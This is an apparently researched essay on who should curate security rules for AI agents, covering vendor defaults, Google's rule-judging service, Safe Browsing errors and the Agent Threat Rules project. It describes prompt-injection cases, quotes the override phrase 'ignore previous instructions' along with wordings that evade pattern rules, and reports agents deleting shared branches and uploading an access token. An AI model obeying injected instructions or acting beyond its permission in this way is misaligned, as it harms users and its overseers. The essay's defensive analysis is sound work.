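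On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions extended this to interactive sessions on nearly every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users who had already chosen another mode could keep it, and organisations could set their own default.

Before the switch, users formally decided on each command, but they approved 97% of the prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they object more readily when they have something substantial to judge. The tester study is more direct evidence that many people approve commands without reading them.

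Someone who does not read a one-line prompt is unlikely to study a long list of rules and rewrite it, so whoever writes the default sets the policy for most users. Anthropic's figures date from before or around the switch, so they cannot show how many people have kept auto mode. The same reasoning would apply to any curator whose rules are on by default.

Users change settings when the checks annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule to permit commands. Nearly all of them had permitted either every command or a category broad enough to have the same effect. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions while it is running, so Anthropic's default overrides a choice that almost half of command-line users had made, although they can restore it by switching modes.

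The default also changes over time. In March, the built-in rules blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version the whole team builds on. The current rules allow it, as long as the content does not break another rule. A team that had never opened its settings moved to the new policy without deciding to, unless the project had its own protection for that branch.

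Defaults can also displace an organisation's own rules. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on lists of permitted commands that its staff maintained by hand.

### Websites that Claude in Chrome will not open

Anthropic maintains a deny-list of sites for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* names two blocked categories, adult sites and known piracy sites, and says that Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site. Anthropic also blocked financial services when it announced the extension's pilot in August 2025.

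In ACS's terms, the verdict on a bank's website has changed from "deny" to "escalate". Customers can now use the agent for more tasks, although Anthropic still strongly advises them not to manage financial accounts with it and prohibits Claude from trading shares. The new rule protects users only if they consider each request before answering it, and it will stop very little if they approve requests as readily as Claude Code users approved commands.

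The safety page lists the categories but not the sites in them. It states that the list is probably incomplete and gives an email address for reporting missed sites. It doesn't describe any way for owners to find out that their site is on the list or to appeal. If the list wrongly classed an archive of out-of-copyright films as a piracy site, the archive would lose visits from everyone who used the extension, and its owner might never learn why. Google's browser warning list at least lets site owners ask for a review.

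Companies that use the extension have more control. Anthropic lets their administrators restrict Claude to an allow-list of sites or add their own deny-list to the default categories, but it offers site owners no such settings.

### Google's alternative: the customer writes the rule

Google offers a service in which a customer's legal or compliance team writes rules in plain English, and a language model supplied by Google decides whether each tool call complies. Pogorelec (2026) described the service in November, while it was still in preview, in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*.

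Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives the example of a rule against automatic refunds of more than $75. A customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the agent's model proposes issuing it. A gateway between the model and the agent intercepts the proposal, looks up the company's rules for that agent and passes them to the judge with the conversation. The judge returns "deny", and the agent receives an explanation instead of the tool call.

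The judge also checks whether the action matches what the user asked for. This check is on by default and needs no written rules. A tool call must normally pass both checks. In an example Pogorelec reports, a company allows its finance agent to send unreleased results only to internal addresses. An email to the financial controller goes through, but one to an outside investor breaks the rule. The agent then reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

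The customer decides which rules to admit and when to remove them, so it does the most important parts of a curator's work. But Google provides the model that applies the rules, and their wording leaves a lot to the model's interpretation, such as whether a remark about strong sales counts as "unreleased results". Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run that only records them. For a simple $75 limit, a conventional engine such as the one in Microsoft's toolkit would give the same answer every time.

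A company that writes its own rules can suit them to its business, and it avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues found with unstated limits. But writing rules takes work, so a small firm without a compliance team may end up with only the default check. And if one bank writes a good rule after an attack, no other bank receives it. Claude Code's defaults, by contrast, protect customers that have written no rules, and all customers who keep the defaults receive the same improvements.

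### The case for vendors, and the objections

Supporters of vendor control can argue that vendors see incidents first, can release a new rule immediately, and have the money and legal identity to answer for mistakes in court. Each claim is at least partly true.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and several of its examples of blocked actions come from that log. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An outside community would not have known about either incident until Anthropic described it. Outsiders also cannot see which incidents Anthropic has left out or check whether a serious case led to no rule, and a rival cannot test its own agent against the whole log. Even with the records, a vendor may not detect an incident promptly,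 as the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. The vendor's early view of incidents is a good reason to let it propose rules, but it does little to justify keeping the evidence private.

The claim about speed is easier to defend, because customers who keep the defaults receive new rules with each software update. For example, Anthropic has used these updates to block agents from reading the login details of the machine they run on. It is also moving the checks to its own servers, which should let it change some rules without waiting for customers to update. However, this shortens only the distribution part of update latency.

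A vendor can loosen a rule just as fast, and it has a commercial reason to. Every false block affects a paying customer, while the harm from a missed block may fall on someone who isn't a customer. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

Suppose that one tool call in 1,000 is harmful. According to Anthropic's engineering tests, adding the classifier's slower stage would then prevent about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 calls and let through about one more harmful action. That is well worth it if the action deletes a scratch file, but not if it wipes a hospital's records. Anthropic alone chose this balance, although an outside curator would face the same trade-off and might well make the same choice.

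None of this proves that commercial interests have captured the policies. The list of default blocks has grown in several releases, and a vendor whose agent destroyed customers' data would soon lose business. The looser rules for main branches and financial sites may correct earlier false blocks. To tell a justified correction from a concession to sales, a reviewer would need the complaints and incident reports behind each change.

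Liability should make a vendor careful, since an injured person can sue a company more easily than a loose group of volunteers. But in its guidance for the Chrome extension, Anthropic tells users, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including messages and purchases. Such a term may help Anthropic in a dispute with its customer, but it does not bind an outsider who never agreed to it. To sue, though, that person would first have to find out whose agent caused the harm.

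Vendor control also produces different rules for each product. A company that uses three coding agents has to describe its trusted repositories three times and learn three sets of exceptions. Even with identical wording, models can decide differently. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same checking procedure and the same 227 actions, miss rates under the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%. Google's service reduces the problem for companies that route their agents through it, because it accepts models from several vendors, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

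Differences between vendors' policies matter most for targets known to be harmful, where the same rule would suit everyone. If Anthropic discovers that a software package steals passwords, it can have Claude Code refuse the package that day. Other companies' agents may keep installing it until their own vendors find out.

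## Browser warning lists: one company's list used by its rivals

Browser makers reduce this kind of delay by sharing a list. A phishing page, which imitates a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords, is as dangerous in Firefox as in Chrome. Google finds such pages and puts them on a deny-list called Safe Browsing. Most major browsers use the list, including some that compete with Google's Chrome, and Google (2024) reported that it reached more than 5 billion devices. Google curates the list, and each browser enforces it on its users' devices.

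### From a suspicious page to a warning

Google is well placed to find dangerous pages because it already reads much of the web for its search engine. It checks the pages it indexes for malicious scripts and downloads, adds dangerous ones to the list, and also uses reports from the public. In its advice to site owners, Google concedes that the list can't cover every risky site and may include some safe ones.

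For years, Chrome's standard protection compared each address with a copy of the list on the user's device. To save space, the copy held hash prefixes instead of addresses. A hash function turns an address into a 32-byte value, and the prefix is its first 4 bytes. There are about 4.3 billion possible prefixes, so different addresses can share one. If the list had a million entries, roughly one harmless address in 4,300 would match a prefix by chance. When Chrome found a match, it requested the full hashes that began with that prefix and warned the user only if one of them matched the full hash of the address. Chrome also hashes shorter forms of an address, such as the domain alone, so one entry can cover an entire site.

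In March 2024 Google moved the standard check to a list on its own servers, which it can update as soon as it finds a page. The check now has five steps:

1. Chrome looks for the address in a stored list of safe ones.
2. If the address isn't there, Chrome computes its hash, cuts it to the 4-byte prefix and encrypts the prefix.
3. Chrome sends the result to a privacy server run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address and passes the rest to Google.
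4. Google decrypts the prefix and returns the full hashes of any dangerous pages that share it.
5. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the address and warns the user if one matches.

Google sees the prefix but not who sent it, and Fastly sees who sent it but cannot read the prefix. If several requests fail in a row, Chrome temporarily goes back to the copy on the device.

Google gave Chrome the faster check first. It planned to offer the check to other developers for non-commercial uses, which would exclude companies that sell agents. Rivals that rely on the list therefore depend on Google's terms as well as its judgement.

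### How long pages stay unlisted

Google made the change because most unsafe sites now exist for less than 10 minutes, while Chrome refreshed its local copy of the list only every 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose Google had found every unsafe site the moment it appeared, half of the sites disappeared within 10 minutes, and their lifetimes followed the exponential pattern assumed earlier for update latency. A copy refreshed every 30 minutes could then have stopped about 42% of the activity on them, and a copy refreshed every 60 minutes about 24%.

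Real-time lookups remove this wait, but Google expected them to block only 25% more phishing attempts, according to 9to5Google. One likely reason is that Google still needs time to find each phishing page. Another is that the most visited pages may last longer than the typical one. Chrome's optional Enhanced protection aims to improve detection by sending Google more data about the pages a user visits and using machine-learning models to check pages that are not yet on the list.

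Outside measurements also suggest that detection is a large part of the delay. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, a study from when people added anti-phishing toolbars to their browsers, followed 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the lists it tested caught under 20% of the pages at the start. After 12 hours they had caught between 47% and 83%, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours. Two tools that also looked for suspicious features in the page caught significantly more at the start.

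Researchers who collect live phishing pages rarely know when each one first appeared. Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *PhishTime* by making their own. They found phishing sites that the lists had missed, copied their main features into harmless sites, and reported the copies to the companies behind the lists. They launched 2,862 of these copies over nine months. Because they chose when to report each one, they could time the response exactly and repeat the test to see whether it improved.

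Their copies included the tricks that real phishing sites use to avoid detection. A site may show a harmless page to Google's scanner and the fake login page to everyone else. A malicious connector for agents could similarly behave well during a curator's tests. Outsiders could measure how well a curator detects such evasion by publishing harmless connectors that imitate known attacks and timing the curator's response.

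### The error of 31 January 2009

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google labelled almost every search result worldwide as a site that might harm the user's computer, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009). Users who clicked a result reached a warning page instead of the site.

Someone at Google had added "/" to the file of harmful addresses. Every web address contains a slash, so the software treated them all as harmful. According to Google's statement, reprinted in Computerworld's *Google dnes hodnotil vsechny stranky jako nebezpecne*, the errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time because Google released updates to groups of users in turn. Engineers restored the earlier file, and the warnings began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25. Each user had the problem for about 40 minutes.

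Releasing the update in stages did little to contain the mistake, because the update reached the last group only 13 minutes after the first, and half an hour before the correction reached anyone. A longer gap between groups would have given the engineers time to stop the release, but a half-hour pause before every update would make a list nearly useless against pages that last 10 minutes. An automatic test is better suited to a list that has to be updated quickly. If Google had first tested the new file on a thousand well-known harmless sites, the file would have blocked all of them, and the software could have rejected the update within seconds. Google promised "more robust file checks" afterwards.

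The warning page also linked to StopBadware.org, a non-profit that helped Google set the criteria for the list and helped site owners get off it. Dark Reading's *Google typo causes malware warning misfire* reports that so many people followed the link that StopBadware's site went offline. Site owners therefore lost a source of help on the morning Google wrongly listed all their sites. According to Computerworld's *Human error caused Google search bug*, Google's first account of the error seemed to blame StopBadware, although the mistake was Google's. When several organisations share curation, each entry needs a record of who approved it.

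### Immich's appeal

A wrongful listing of one site gets far less attention. Immich is a free photo-storage program that people run on their own servers. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how browsers began showing a full-page red warning on all the project's immich.cloud sites in October 2025. Some users reported the same warning on their own installations. The team worked out what had happened from these complaints and from warnings on its internal sites.

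After a few days the team concluded that the warning would not go away on its own. The official way to appeal was through Google Search Console, a service for site owners that requires a Google account. There, Google reported that pages on the site tried to trick visitors into doing something dangerous. The pages it listed were all preview sites, temporary copies of Immich that the developers use to test code changes. Google had apparently mistaken them for imitations of Immich, and the warning covered the whole domain.

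Google asked on its appeal form how the owner had fixed the problem and warned that a request without a fix would lead to longer reviews. Immich had nothing to fix, so the team explained that the sites were its own. Google accepted this "a day or two later".

Google had removed the entry without correcting whatever produced it, and it listed the domain again when a developer created another preview. The team's best guess was that Google's software had found the new address on GitHub, where the project publishes its code, and repeated the original mistake. The team decided to move the previews to a separate domain so that the next listing would do less damage.

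Of the five conditions for accountability set out earlier, Google gave Immich an appeal and part of a reason. But Immich had to discover the listing itself and never learned what evidence Google had. Clear notice is even more important for owners whose sites really are dangerous. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* (2016) says that many listed sites are personal blogs or small business pages that an attacker has broken into, and that many of their owners are unaware of it.

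Immich also had no way to penalise Google for the mistake. It could not switch to another list, because visitors choose their own browsers. Appealing to Mozilla would not have helped, since Firefox takes its entries from Google. Sharing a list saves rival browser makers work, but it leaves site owners with only one place to appeal.

Immich competes with Google Photos, but there is little reason to think Google listed it to hurt a rival. Google withdrew the first entry quickly, and Rasmussen says many other self-hosted projects have had similar trouble. Still, an outsider cannot rule out that motive without seeing why Google's software flagged those pages.

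### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

American courts have considered a case in which a security company flagged a competitor's products. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell programs that find and remove malicious software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" in late 2016 to include any program that, in its view, users did not seem to like. Its software immediately began to flag Enigma's two most popular programs. Enigma alleges that the software also blocked them.

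Enigma sued, claiming that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. It later added that the listing was retaliation for a lawsuit against a review site that Enigma says earned commissions from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into buying them.

The first dispute was about immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects a company that helps users block material the company considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A district court dismissed the case on that basis. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision two to one. It held that the immunity does not cover blocking a rival's software to suppress competition, and that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue. The dissenting judge objected that the law's wording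 makes no exception for competitors.

The district court dismissed the case again in 2021, reasoning that words such as "malicious" and "threat" express opinions, whereas a false advertising claim needs a false statement of fact. A different Ninth Circuit panel disagreed in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), again by two to one. The majority said that when a security company calls a program malicious, people will take this to mean that it is malware, which an expert can largely verify. The majority found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to count as a fact. The dissenting judge warned that security companies would now have to fear a lawsuit whenever a court might disagree with a classification.

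In June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss the case a third time. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, explains that the labels could count as advertising because, according to Enigma, they appeared during a free trial and next to an "Upgrade Now" button. Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints and that customers had cancelled orders. The order in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) gave Malwarebytes two weeks to answer the complaint. More than seven years after the first block, the courts had decided only whether Enigma's claims would be sufficient if true, not whether Malwarebytes acted to harm a rival or whether Enigma's programs deserved the label.

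An agent vendor that blocks a rival's connector could face the same claims, especially if it calls the connector malicious and offers its own as a replacement. A vaguer label would reduce the risk of a false-advertising claim but give users less information. A better protection is to describe what the connector does, such as sending file contents to an undisclosed address, and to keep the evidence. Enigma based much of its argument on the timing and subjectivity of the new criteria, so a vendor should also publish specific criteria before using them and apply them to its own products.

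The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the rulings will do more harm than good. In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, he expects most security companies never to list a competitor again, even when users would benefit. He offers no data on what companies have done since, but they have an incentive to leave rivals off the list, because doing so ends the risk of a lawsuit. Users who then install a bad program may never know that the company had considered blocking it. A curator can therefore be too lenient towards rivals as well as too harsh. A curator that sells nothing has less to fear, because it would be hard to accuse it of blocking a product to win that product's customers.

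### How far agents can use the same model

Agents could use a list like Safe Browsing to check web addresses, software packages and connectors. There could be exceptions for the few people with a good reason to open a dangerous page, such as researchers and the owner of a hacked site.

The method works less well for actions. Safe Browsing looks for exact matches, but an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. On a Linux computer, the commands `rm -rf data` and `rm -fr data` both delete the folder "data" but have unrelated hashes. Even an exact match may be a false alarm, because the user may want the folder deleted.

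Checks that depend on context are also harder to keep private. Google can look up a web address from a hash prefix without knowing who sent it. A central server judging whether an agent may email a file to an outside company would need to know the recipient, the sender's role and the sensitivity of the file. Few companies would send this information to a competitor. A curator can still publish the rule, but each deployment should evaluate it locally.

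A browser warning also relies on somebody looking at the screen. Someone who knows that Immich's site is safe can click on "Details" and then on a small link to continue, though Rasmussen thinks that few visitors would. The closest equivalent in ACS is the "escalate" verdict, under which a wrong entry can end an overnight task because nobody is there to approve the action. Letting the agent click through by itself would be worse, because an attacker's hidden instructions could tell it to. An error like the one in 2009 would stop every unattended agent that needed the web, and nobody would be there to notice that the warnings were obviously wrong.

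If the list blocks a download page, an agent may also look for the same file on another site. That helps when the block was a mistake, but a copy of a malicious file is probably malicious too. The curator can list the file's hash as well as its address, so that the host can check the hash before the agent opens the file.

An agent's requests may bypass the browser. While visitors to Immich's sites saw the warning, the project's map server seemed to work normally, because other software requested the maps in the background and no person opened a page there. Agents fetch a lot of material this way. A company that relies on the browser's warnings would leave these requests unchecked, so the host must check the list before every tool call that can reach the internet.

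The timing of the check also matters more for agents. In 2024 Google was preparing to let pages load while Chrome waited for the result. A person who sees the warning a moment later can still leave before typing a password, but by then an agent may already have read an attacker's instructions or submitted a form. An agent should wait for the result, and a short delay matters less to one working alone than to a person waiting for a page.

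If the list's server fails, most agents are better off having their host use its most recent copy of the list, as Chrome does, than stopping all work. The copy will miss the newest threats but still block the older ones. The host can hold back only the actions that would do serious damage if the copy were out of date, such as installing a package that appeared an hour ago.

No one can observe agents as broadly as Google can observe the web. Google can find a phishing page because its software can visit the same page as the victims. A curator of agent policies can scan public packages and connectors in much the same way, but it cannot scan the private records of what agents have done.

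## Community-maintained rules

Volunteers can scan what is public, pool reports from users of different agents, and publish the resulting rules for everyone. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is one such project, started in early 2026 by Adam Lin, an independent developer in Taiwan. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the rules for free. Most of the rules match dangerous patterns in the text an agent reads or produces, such as a command to ignore its instructions.

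### How a rule enters the pack

Each ATR rule is a text file with an identifying number, a severity, the field to inspect (such as a tool call's arguments) and at least one pattern to look for. The file also includes tests. An experimental rule needs at least one attack that must trigger it and one harmless input that must not, while a stable rule needs five of each.

*agent-threat-rules*, Socket's copy of the project's documentation, gives an example rule that matches the phrase "ignore previous instructions", with or without "all" after "ignore". The rule must trigger on a request to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt, but not on "Please ignore the typo in my previous message".

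Anyone can propose a rule by filling in a form on the code-sharing site GitHub with the type of attack, a description and an example. A bot turns the form into a draft, and then someone writes the pattern. The project also uses a language model to draft rules and tests from newly discovered attacks, according to Agent Threat Rules' *Contribute*. A draft must pass community review and a test for false alarms before it joins the pack. Users can report ways around a rule or harmless text that triggers it, and confirmed reports become new tests.

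The process can be quick. On 7 May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its software for building agents. On 11 May Microsoft's Copilot coding agent submitted tests to the Agent Governance Toolkit that relied on ATR to detect attacks on these vulnerabilities. ATR released two new rules a little over two hours later, though they matched only two of the four test cases. Most of the delay was the four days between the disclosure and Copilot's submission.

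### What the rules catch

ATR publishes its recall (the share of attacks that trigger at least one rule) on many sets of test attacks. Two of the sets below come from garak, Nvidia's tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The June figures are from Agent Threat Rules.

| Test set | Attacks | Recall, 23 May 2026 | Recall, 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected from real use | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
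| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The project advertises the result on the first set. The wider garak set includes attack types that the patterns deliberately do not target, and PromptBench and PromptInject consist of attacks that researchers have reworded.

In Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, Lin points out that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. A rule's tests contain the wording its author had in mind, so the rule can pass them and still miss attacks phrased differently. The example pattern would miss "ignore the previous instructions", which has one extra word, and "disregard what you were told earlier". Another rule might catch either phrase, but hundreds of rules will miss an attack if none of their authors anticipated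 its wording. More rules do not necessarily help. Between the two measurements, the pack grew from about 440 rules to 652, but recall on the wider garak set barely changed.

False alarms add up in the same way. By default ATR runs every rule it has not retired, and in version 3.5.0 this triggered on about 9% of 65,000 harmless samples. If the rules made mistakes independently, each would need to trigger on only one harmless sample in 7,000 to produce that result:

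1 − (1 − 1/7,000)^652 ≈ 0.09

Five harmless test cases would almost never reveal an error that rare. The rules also looked much more precise on a smaller benchmark of 498 labelled skills (packaged instructions that give an agent a new ability), where their false-alarm rate was 0.20%.

ATR's default setting is meant for advice and evaluation. For automatic blocking, ATR has a stricter setting that uses only stable rules with an additional check and flags about 0.24% of the harmless samples. If an agent's actions resembled those samples, 200 checks a day would produce 18 false alarms a day under the default and about one every two days under the stricter setting. But the stricter setting catches fewer attacks, so its recall is lower than the table shows.

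ATR used its rules to scan 96,096 skills from four public registries, flagged about 1,300 (1.35%), and confirmed 751 as malicious. A volunteer project could do this without access to anyone's private records.

Attacks spread over several steps are harder to catch. The project's Python engine examines one event at a time, so it would miss a data leak in which reading a database and sending an email each look harmless. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Cisco, which uses ATR, released its own open rule language for such sequences.

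### Where the rules run

Cisco merged 34 ATR rules into its scanner for agent skills three days after Lin submitted them, and added the full pack in April 2026. Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, added some of the rules to its agent security tool, Sage, in May. The threat-sharing platform MISP has added ATR's rule numbers to its vocabulary, and FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)* links three of the rules to a governance framework for AI in finance.

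Microsoft (2026) hopes to hand its Agent Governance Toolkit to a foundation. It added 15 ATR rules to the toolkit on 13 April, then on 26 April expanded the set to 287 and added a workflow that synchronises them with ATR every week. A new rule therefore reaches the toolkit three and a half days after its release on average. ATR released the Semantic Kernel rules four days after disclosure, which would bring the total latency to about 7.5 days. By the formula used earlier, a policy with that latency could stop at most 78% of the activity of threats that last 30 days on average.

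ATR's rules are less central to the toolkit than the project's description of itself as "in production" at Microsoft suggests. The first batch went into a folder of community examples. In May, Lin (posting as eeee2345, 2026) proposed in *examples* that the toolkit's core include a command to import ATR rules. A Microsoft maintainer refused to make the core depend on an outside project and accepted the code only as another example. Companies can choose whether to run the examples, so the number of toolkit users does not show how many agents ATR protects.

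### Many observers, few reviewers

Supporters of community rules argue that because anyone can inspect them, people find mistakes sooner than they would inside one company. A review at Gen Digital partly supports this. In *threats*, Lin offered the company seven more rules for Sage and an optional workflow that would fetch new rules every week and open a draft for a person to approve.

The reviewer rejected three of the seven rules. One would have triggered whenever an agent wrote a shell script (a file of operating system commands), and another would have triggered on `eval()`, a function that appears in many ordinary JavaScript tools. Lin had found no false alarms when testing the original rules on 432 harmless samples. But Sage's users write software with their agents, and the reviewer suspected their work looked very different from those samples. Gen Digital had already removed some of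 ATR's earlier rules for the same reason. Lin withdrew the three rules and wrote tests for the other four.

The reviewer found these problems by reading the patterns, which a closed rule pack would have hidden. But the reviewer was protecting Gen Digital's own users, and the decision applied only to Sage. Other adopters would have had to find the same mistakes themselves unless ATR changed the original rules.

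ATR has fewer people to do this work. The project's website calls it "a community-governed open standard", but one person decides what goes in. In Manifund's *Agent Threat Rules*, a grant proposal from May 2026, Lin describes building the project alone using AI tools, with a human checking every rule. The project had 330 rules after 60 days, an average of 5.5 a day. That pace leaves little time to test each pattern on the work of different kinds of users.

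Open contribution also lets attackers tamper with the rules. A hostile contributor could propose a pattern that blocks a competitor's tool, or quietly narrow an existing one so that a particular attack gets through. The best-known case of an attacker slowly infiltrating an open project is XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor spent more than two years gaining the trust of its overworked main maintainer, became a maintainer too, and added a back door, which a Microsoft engineer discovered in 2024.

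Attackers can also bypass human reviewers by targeting a project's automation. In February 2026, an automated campaign searched public repositories for a common mistake in how they process proposed changes. It took over the repository of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. According to Elastic, the resulting attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines.

The Sage reviewer refused the weekly workflow because of this kind of risk. The workflow would have run ATR's software with permission to change Sage's repository, so anyone who compromised that software could have bypassed the approval step. The reviewer instead accepted a script that a person would run by hand. This makes updates slower, but somebody at Gen Digital sees each rule before customers receive it.

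Some users also have difficulty checking where an update came from. *pyATR*, the page for Agent Threat Rules' Python package, lists files without provenance records, which let users verify how and where a file was built. A stolen password could therefore be enough to publish a fake version of the package that looks like any other release.

### The single maintainer

In software development, a project's "bus factor" is the number of people who would have to disappear before it stopped. ATR has a bus factor of one. Its documentation for version 3.5.0, with measurements from June 2026, still named Lin as the only maintainer, and a planned nine-seat steering committee did not yet exist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is stricter. Its *Governance* requires at least two leaders for every project.

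If Lin fell ill, the weekly synchronisation would still run but would bring no new rules. Adopters might not notice for some time, because an unmaintained pack looks the same as a maintained one in a quiet week. If Lin had too much work, reports of false alarms could also wait while new attacks took priority.

In a grant proposal, Lin calls reliance on one maintainer the project's largest risk and asks for $30,000 to $75,000, partly to bring in two more. With only $30,000, Lin would first pay for more rules, compliance work and a security audit, and postpone the governance work. This is understandable, since new rules attract adopters, but it would leave the project dependent on one maintainer.

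At the time of the proposal, the project had received no outside money and Lin was living on savings. The funding page, Open Collective's *Agent Threat Rules*, shows a balance of $0.00 and describes the work as "one maintainer's nights and weekends". The targets are $2,000 a month for basic costs and $8,000 a month for a second maintainer. Companies with far larger budgets were already using the rules, and the licence doesn't require them to contribute.

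### What sponsors can buy

A Gold sponsor pays $5,000 a month and gets direct access and a monthly call with the maintainer. The funding page also offers partner contracts for roughly $20,000 to $200,000 or more a year. Partners get a named contact, updates within 24 hours for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and rules that credit them as co-authors. The main documentation no longer gives prices for these contracts, but the Python package's page still advertised them in late October 2026.

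Two Gold sponsors would bring in $10,000 a month, enough for a second maintainer. Each would provide half of the project's income, so if either left, the remaining $5,000 would not cover the second maintainer. The project would then fail the earlier test of whether a curator could survive the loss of its largest funder.

Co-authored rules have a legitimate use, because a company that has suffered an attack may understand it best. But a partner could choose a pattern that catches a rival's connector but not its own. ATR publishes every payment, so outsiders could see who the sponsors are, though not what they ask for in private calls. ATR's balance was zero, so there was nobody to exert this influence.

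Lin also has a commercial interest in the rules as the founder of PanGuard, which sells products based on ATR. The grant proposal discloses this, says PanGuard has no revenue yet and promises that the grant will pay only for the open project. However, ATR's larger sponsors get their logos on PanGuard's website, so the two are not fully separate. If PanGuard starts to earn money, Lin will have a reason to put the best new rules in the paid product first.

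### Copying, leaving and choosing

An unhappy adopter can copy ATR's rules and maintain them separately. Lin's grant proposal relies on this as a fallback if the project runs out of time or money. InnerWarden's *Agent Threat Rules* looks like such a copy. It has its own engine, but only two recorded changes and 71 rules, compared with 652 in the main project. Copying the files is quick, but keeping them current takes the same work that ATR has trouble paying for. Cisco or Microsoft could afford that work, but a small company probably could not.

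Leaving also becomes harder as more tools depend on the project. The ATR website promises "No lock-in", and the licence supports this. Yet the grant proposal says that "switching costs are real" for Microsoft and Cisco and counts this as protection against a competing standard. Both statements can be true, because a company that is free to leave may still have to rewrite its integration.

OpenAgentLock, another open-source project for controlling agents, lets anyone host a registry of rules, which makes it easier to change curators. A hospital group could run one for its members, and a security researcher could run another. No single maintainer has to approve every rule, and users can drop a registry they no longer trust. But each user has to decide which registries to trust, and a new registry has no track record to judge and could be hosted by an attacker.

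Rampart, also open source, limits the harm a bad choice can do. A policy it synchronises from elsewhere cannot weaken the local one, even if an attacker takes over the source. Like any added deny-list, the outside policy can still block too much. It can also leave a gap if its curator deletes a rule that a company relied on but never copied into its own policy. Companies should therefore keep their most important bans in their local policy, even if a shared policy already contains them.

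The chat network Matrix is an older example of communities choosing whose bans to follow. Independent operators run its servers, so no central moderator can ban a spammer everywhere. Instead, volunteers publish policy lists of users, rooms or servers they recommend banning, usually with a reason. A community subscribes to the lists it trusts, and its moderation software applies the bans. The community can ignore a recommendation or unsubscribe without leaving the network.

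Choice among lists helps subscribers more than the people listed. Someone listed by mistake has to persuade the list's curators to remove the entry, or persuade each community that follows the list to ignore it. If three lists have copied the entry, that person may have to appeal three times. The author of a harmless agent connector would face the same problem if several registries copied a mistaken rule against it.

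### Appeals and liability

ATR meets the first condition for accountability well, since anyone can read a rule, its tests and its change history. Its appeals process is weaker because there is a single maintainer, so when a user reports a false alarm, the person who accepted the rule also decides whether to change it. Users then have to wait for their supplier's next update to receive any correction.

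Suing over a mistake in a rule would be difficult. The rules come "as is" under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability for any damage. A developer whose connector was wrongly flagged may never have agreed to that licence, but would still have to sue an individual volunteer whose project has no money. If several people had worked on the rule, it might also be unclear who was responsible.

Companies that build the rules into their products are easier to hold to account. A customer who buys a security product has a contract with the seller, even if someone else wrote the rules in it, so the seller has a reason to test them first, as Gen Digital did. Free tools offer less protection. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, has the same MIT licence as ATR. An ATR partner contract can guarantee faster updates for the partner, but not for a developer whose connector a rule has blocked.

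## Threat-intelligence sharing: why organisations contribute or hold back

Agent Threat Rules relies mainly on attacks that anyone can study. But much of the best evidence is in the private logs of organisations that were attacked, and security teams have built channels to share it since the late 1990s. They call this material threat intelligence, and most of it is indicators such as file hashes and web addresses. A curator of agent policies could use the same channels, but many organisations that join them receive far more than they contribute.

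### How an indicator reaches other members

Suppose a bank's analyst finds malware in an email attachment. The analyst records the file's hash, the sender's address and the domain the malware contacts, removes any customer details, and may ask a lawyer to check the rest.

The bank then sends the indicators to its information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central hubs for owners and operators in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. The centre's staff can compare the bank's report with others, remove the bank's name and decide who members may share the report with.

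Many sharing groups use MISP, an open-source platform. The bank enters its three indicators as one event and chooses who may see it: its own staff, the members on that server, the members on connected servers, or everyone. Once the bank publishes the event, connected servers copy it if they have permission. Other members can report that they have seen the same indicator, flag it as a false alarm or propose a correction. The organisation that created the event decides whether to accept a correction, so it judges challenges to its own claims.

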